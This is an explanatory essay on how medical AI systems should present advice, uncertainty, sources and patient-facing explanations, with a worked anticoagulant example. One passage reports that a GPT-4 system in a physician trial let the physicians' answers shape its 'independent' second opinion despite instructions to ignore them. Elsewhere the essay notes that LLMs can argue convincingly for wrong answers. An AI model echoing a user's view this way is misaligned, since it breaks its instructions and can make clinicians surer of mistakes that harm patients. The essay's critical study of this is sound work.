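WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) covers LLMs and related models that also handle images and other data. Its most concrete advice is about warnings. Organisations that offer these models should not put known risks in fine print, and users should get reminders that a machine wrote the text. WHO also suggests that laws could stop LLMs from using phrases such as "I think" or "I suggest", which make them sound human. Doctors should tell patients when an LLM's information has contributed to a decision. A case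 study, WHO's *Informed consent during clinical care*, adds that they should try to explain why they are using AI, how it works, what data it collects and what its weaknesses are. A doctor could follow all of this advice without explaining the reasons for a patient's own treatment.

*FUTURE-AI* (2025), a consensus guideline from 117 experts in 50 countries, separates traceability from explainability, though people often lump the two together. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* notes that the guideline puts the provenance of data and the handling of missing data under traceability. The guideline also doesn't require every system to provide explanations. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, it says developers should discuss what kind of explanation a tool needs before they build the model. This is sensible because a developer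 who waits until the end can often add only a heat map or a ranked list.

In its 2025 policy, the American Medical Association calls for explanations that physicians can access, interpret and act on. It wants an independent body, such as a regulator or a medical society, to judge whether a tool provides them, so that doctors don't have to rely on the developer's claims. That body would still need a test to apply. The Coalition for Health AI, an American group of hospitals and technology companies, is the most specific. Its model card is a form with fields for the intended use, the patients, the training data, the performance results and the known risks. Like ONC's model cards, it describes the product rather than the individual patient's case.

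*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* comes closer to describing how a single recommendation should be explained. It proposes that clinicians see the evidence behind the output, how uncertain the output is, its relevant limitations and what it means for the decision. Patients should learn in plain language what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options. The article calls for trials of this proposal.

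### Asking for the user's judgement first

One of the simplest measures is to hide the AI's advice until the user has recorded their own decision. A doctor who has already written "no anticoagulant" will notice if the AI recommends one and has a reason to find out why. If she sees the advice first, she may never form a view of her own.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think?*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs on 199 people, who had to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking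 hard. A hospital that chose software based on its doctors' preferences would probably reject the version that best reduces overreliance.

The medical evidence is less clear. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, people seemed to defer more when they saw the AI's diagnosis first, but they were about as accurate in either order.

*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in a trial of 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a colleague. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered with ordinary resources such as Google or UpToDate, then pasted in their answers and got the AI's opinion.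 Both groups could also see a synthesis that listed the diagnoses, showed whether the clinician or the AI had suggested each one, and commented on the evidence for and against it.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

It would be easy to misread these figures as the share of diagnoses that were right. They are average marks on a 19-point scale, which also gave credit for plausible alternatives, for findings that supported or opposed each diagnosis, and for sensible next steps. (The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

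The difference between the two orders was not significant overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own judgement first. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so anything that made physicians follow it more would tend to raise their marks. This makes the result weaker evidence against asking for the doctor's judgement first than it seems. The trial also didn't report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, which are the cases where asking first is meant to help. In the second-opinion group, marks for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's view and fell in 12.

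The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's own answers before they saw the AI, so part of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gains, because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But about a third of the physicians in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

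The trial's most useful finding for designers is that the AI's second opinions were not always independent of the physician's first. In a sample of 29 second-opinion cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 14 times, compared with once in 29 matched cases where the AI had gone first. The AI had instructions to ignore the physician's answers but was sometimes influenced by them anyway. A second opinion is worth less when the first has influenced it, and a physician who takes the agreement as confirmation may become surer of a mistake. The software can easily prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and then showing both.

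Showing the AI's advice only after the physician has answered also takes time. Physicians who answered first spent an average of 57 seconds longer on each case, though that difference could be due to chance. Among those who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. That delay would be minor for a decision about lifelong medication but substantial for a doctor with forty routine results to read.

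### Giving the evidence on both sides

Most explanations are meant to support the answer the AI has already given. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed an alternative called "evaluative AI", in which the doctor names the options she is considering and the program lays out the evidence for and against each one, without recommending any of them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarises his position: an explanation should give a person evidence to weigh, rather than support a conclusion the system has already reached.

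Requiring a program to give reasons for more than one possible diagnosis could help with errors like the one GPT-4V made when it cited a harmless mole's asymmetry as a sign of melanoma. If it had also had to give reasons for thinking the mole was harmless, it might have added that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

But because both groups in Everett and colleagues' trial had the synthesis, which is close to Miller's idea, the trial could not show whether it helped. The AI also failed to provide it in 10% of the second-opinion cases.

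Miller's design has two drawbacks. The doctor has to think of the right option herself, and an AI that never recommends anything may not remind her of a disease she has forgotten. The design also depends on the program representing the evidence fairly. The hint experiments showed that LLMs can write a convincing case for a wrong answer, and two convincing cases could confuse a patient more than one would.

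A milder suggestion, from WHO's 2021 guidance, is for the AI to rank several options when appropriate instead of giving one. In the best evidence on this, a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted a wrong first choice far more often when it headed a list of five, although I would expect a list to encourage comparison. Giving reasons against the first choice might counteract this effect, but that would need its own trial.

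### Putting the source beside the claim

The software could quote the relevant sentence from a source next to each claim, so that the reader doesn't have to follow a link at the end of the answer and search the page for it. It could also check automatically that the quoted words appear in the source, which would eliminate invented quotations. It would be harder to check automatically that the AI has interpreted those words correctly.

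Showing the recorded value also lets users check facts from the patient's record. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI told a physician that a patient had a fever. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and the AI backed down when the physician objected. If the screen had shown "fever (99.6°F)", a doctor could have seen the problem at once.

The evidence on showing sources is mixed. Links made people somewhat better at rejecting wrong answers to trivia questions, but few people opened them. Quoting the source lets people read it without opening a link, but CORA's physicians read the quoted passages and often saw them as supporting wrong answers. Which passage is quoted therefore matters as much as where it appears.

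Quotations take up space, and a short one can mislead by leaving out an exception in the next paragraph, so the full document should be one click away. If it is behind a paywall, the doctor can read only the passage the software selected.

### Uncertainty and missing data

An AI can be uncertain because the case is hard or because it lacks a fact that somebody could find out. An explanation should display these differently. A doctor can use "70% likely" to judge how much weight to give the advice, but if she sees "no kidney test in the past year", she can order the test.

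A confidence percentage is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that advice given with 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time. A hospital can check this by grouping past recommendations by stated confidence and counting how many were right. Everett and colleagues hope that future systems will share calibrated confidence. Even then, the wording around the percentage matters, since Khanna and colleagues found that explanations did more harm when students also saw probabilities.

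Plain words may work better for the public. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. The impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. These results conflict somewhat with WHO's suggestion about human-sounding phrases, because a law that banned "I think" might also ban "I'm not sure", which seems to be one of the few phrases that make people more careful.

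Hedging may also make people ignore good advice, and they will stop noticing a warning that appears on every answer. They are less likely to overlook a list of missing facts, because it changes from patient to patient. Such a list requires the developer to decide in advance which facts matter, because an LLM that has never asked about bleeding may not list it as missing.

### Showing what each type of data suggests

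Some medical AI systems combine several kinds of data, such as an X-ray, blood tests and the patient's history. These systems could show a separate conclusion for each kind of data. If the X-ray suggests pneumonia and the blood tests don't, a doctor might check both more closely.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this idea in a preregistered experiment, but the task was judging used-car prices. The 240 participants, all in Germany or Austria, decided whether the price in each of 16 car advertisements was reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict based on the photographs and the specifications. Half of the participants also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether the two separate verdicts agreed or not.

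| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagreed: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagreed: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People treated agreement between the verdicts as proof and did not act on disagreement. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised accuracy by 3.8 points, but only because the AI was usually right. Showing them raised accuracy by 9.2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.5 points when the AI was wrong, so accuracy would have fallen by about 1.7 points if the AI had been right half the time (0.5 × 9.2 − 0.5 × 12.5).

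The agreement between the two verdicts was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because both came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. A medical AI that reads a scan and a blood test separately may have this weakness too.

The experiment tested car buyers rather than doctors and included only eight wrongly judged cars of each kind. A radiologist knows what a conflict between a scan and a blood test means, while a car buyer may not know what to make of one between photographs and mileage. The AI was also no more likely to be wrong when the verdicts disagreed, but in medicine it might be. The paper suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling the user what the conflict implies about the AI's reliability. That seems a better starting point than always showing them, though it is also untested.

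### Layers for different readers

A layered explanation starts with a few lines and lets the reader open more detail. This is one way to meet WHO's demand that explanations suit the person receiving them. It also means a busy doctor doesn't have to read two pages on the training data.

People in different roles may all want to verify an AI's reasoning, but they aren't always equally able to do so. In a Romanian survey on AI in dentistry, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, 87.8% of respondents said they wouldn't trust an AI recommendation if they couldn't verify its reasoning, and expectations didn't differ significantly between groups. But most patients can't compare an X-ray with the AI's description, as a dentist can.

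Users can miss an error if it is visible only in a layer they don't open. Any information that could overturn the advice should therefore be in the first layer, however short that layer is, while details of the training data can go in the last. Designers also have little agreed guidance on testing such displays, as Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report no consensus on how to evaluate explanations. Of the 274 healthcare papers they examined most closely, they rejected 84 because those papers contained no evaluation with users.

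### Two displays for one patient

Suppose an assistant advises the 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure to take an anticoagulant. An LLM finds the diagnoses in her record, but ordinary code adds up the CHA2DS2-VA points, and the screen shows that same calculation. The explanation of the score is then faithful, as MYCIN's explanations were, and the doctor mainly has to check the inputs.

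| Clinician's screen | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "What would you do?" (the advice stays hidden until she answers) | Detect error | Reduced overreliance outside medicine; unclear in doctors |
| "Anticoagulant advised. Age 72: 1 point. Hypertension, entered March 2019: 1 point. Sex: not counted." | Detect error | Lacks evidence, but easy to check |
| The guideline's sentence on treating at 2 points or more, with its 2024 date and a link to the scoring table | Detect error | Mixed |
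| "If the hypertension entry is wrong: 1 point, consider treatment." | Detect error | Lacks evidence |
| "Against: high blood pressure also raises the risk of major bleeding." | Detect error; prepare for consent | Lacks evidence as a separate measure |
| "Not in the record: past bleeding; any kidney test since November 2025." | Detect error | Lacks evidence |
| Software version, test results and training data (one click away) | Neither; for buyers and investigators | Clinicians reportedly seldom open it |

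The fourth row may be the most valuable, despite the lack of evidence. It shows the doctor the single fact the advice depends on, so she knows what to check in the thirty seconds she has.

I have left out the statement "three guidelines agree", although it would look reassuring. The British and American rules also favour treatment for this woman, but all three guidelines rely on versions of the same score, so a wrong entry for hypertension would affect them all. The car experiment suggests that showing their agreement would persuade the doctor without helping her find the mistake. If the patient had no high blood pressure, the rules would conflict, and the screen should show this.

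The patient's version could read as follows. The numbers are invented, and a real clinic would have to take them from studies of similar patients.

> Dr Shah recommends a medicine that makes blood clots less likely. A computer program suggested it, and Dr Shah has checked the suggestion and agrees. The program used two facts about you: you are 72, and your record lists high blood pressure. Is that right? Your record doesn't show whether you have ever had serious bleeding, for example from your stomach. If you have, Dr Shah needs to know before you start the medicine. Out of 1,000 people like you, about 40 have a stroke each year without the medicine and about 15 with it. About 10 have a serious bleed each year without it and about 20 with it. You can start the medicine, decide against it, or ask for more time. You will need a kidney test before starting it.

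The first paragraph tells the patient that AI was involved and, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends, separates the program's suggestion from the doctor's recommendation. That paragraph, the numbers and the options are there to support consent. The two questions in the middle are meant to catch errors. The patient can't judge a scoring rule, but she knows better than anyone whether she has had a bleed, and she may not realise that it matters unless someone asks. We don't know whether patients given this text would correct more mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers a fictional medical history, planting a false entry in the record and counting how many people report it.

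Her version leaves out the points, the quotation and the software's documentation, though she should be able to ask for them. But it includes one claim she can't verify, that Dr Shah has checked the suggestion. The software could at least withhold that sentence until Dr Shah has entered her own decision.
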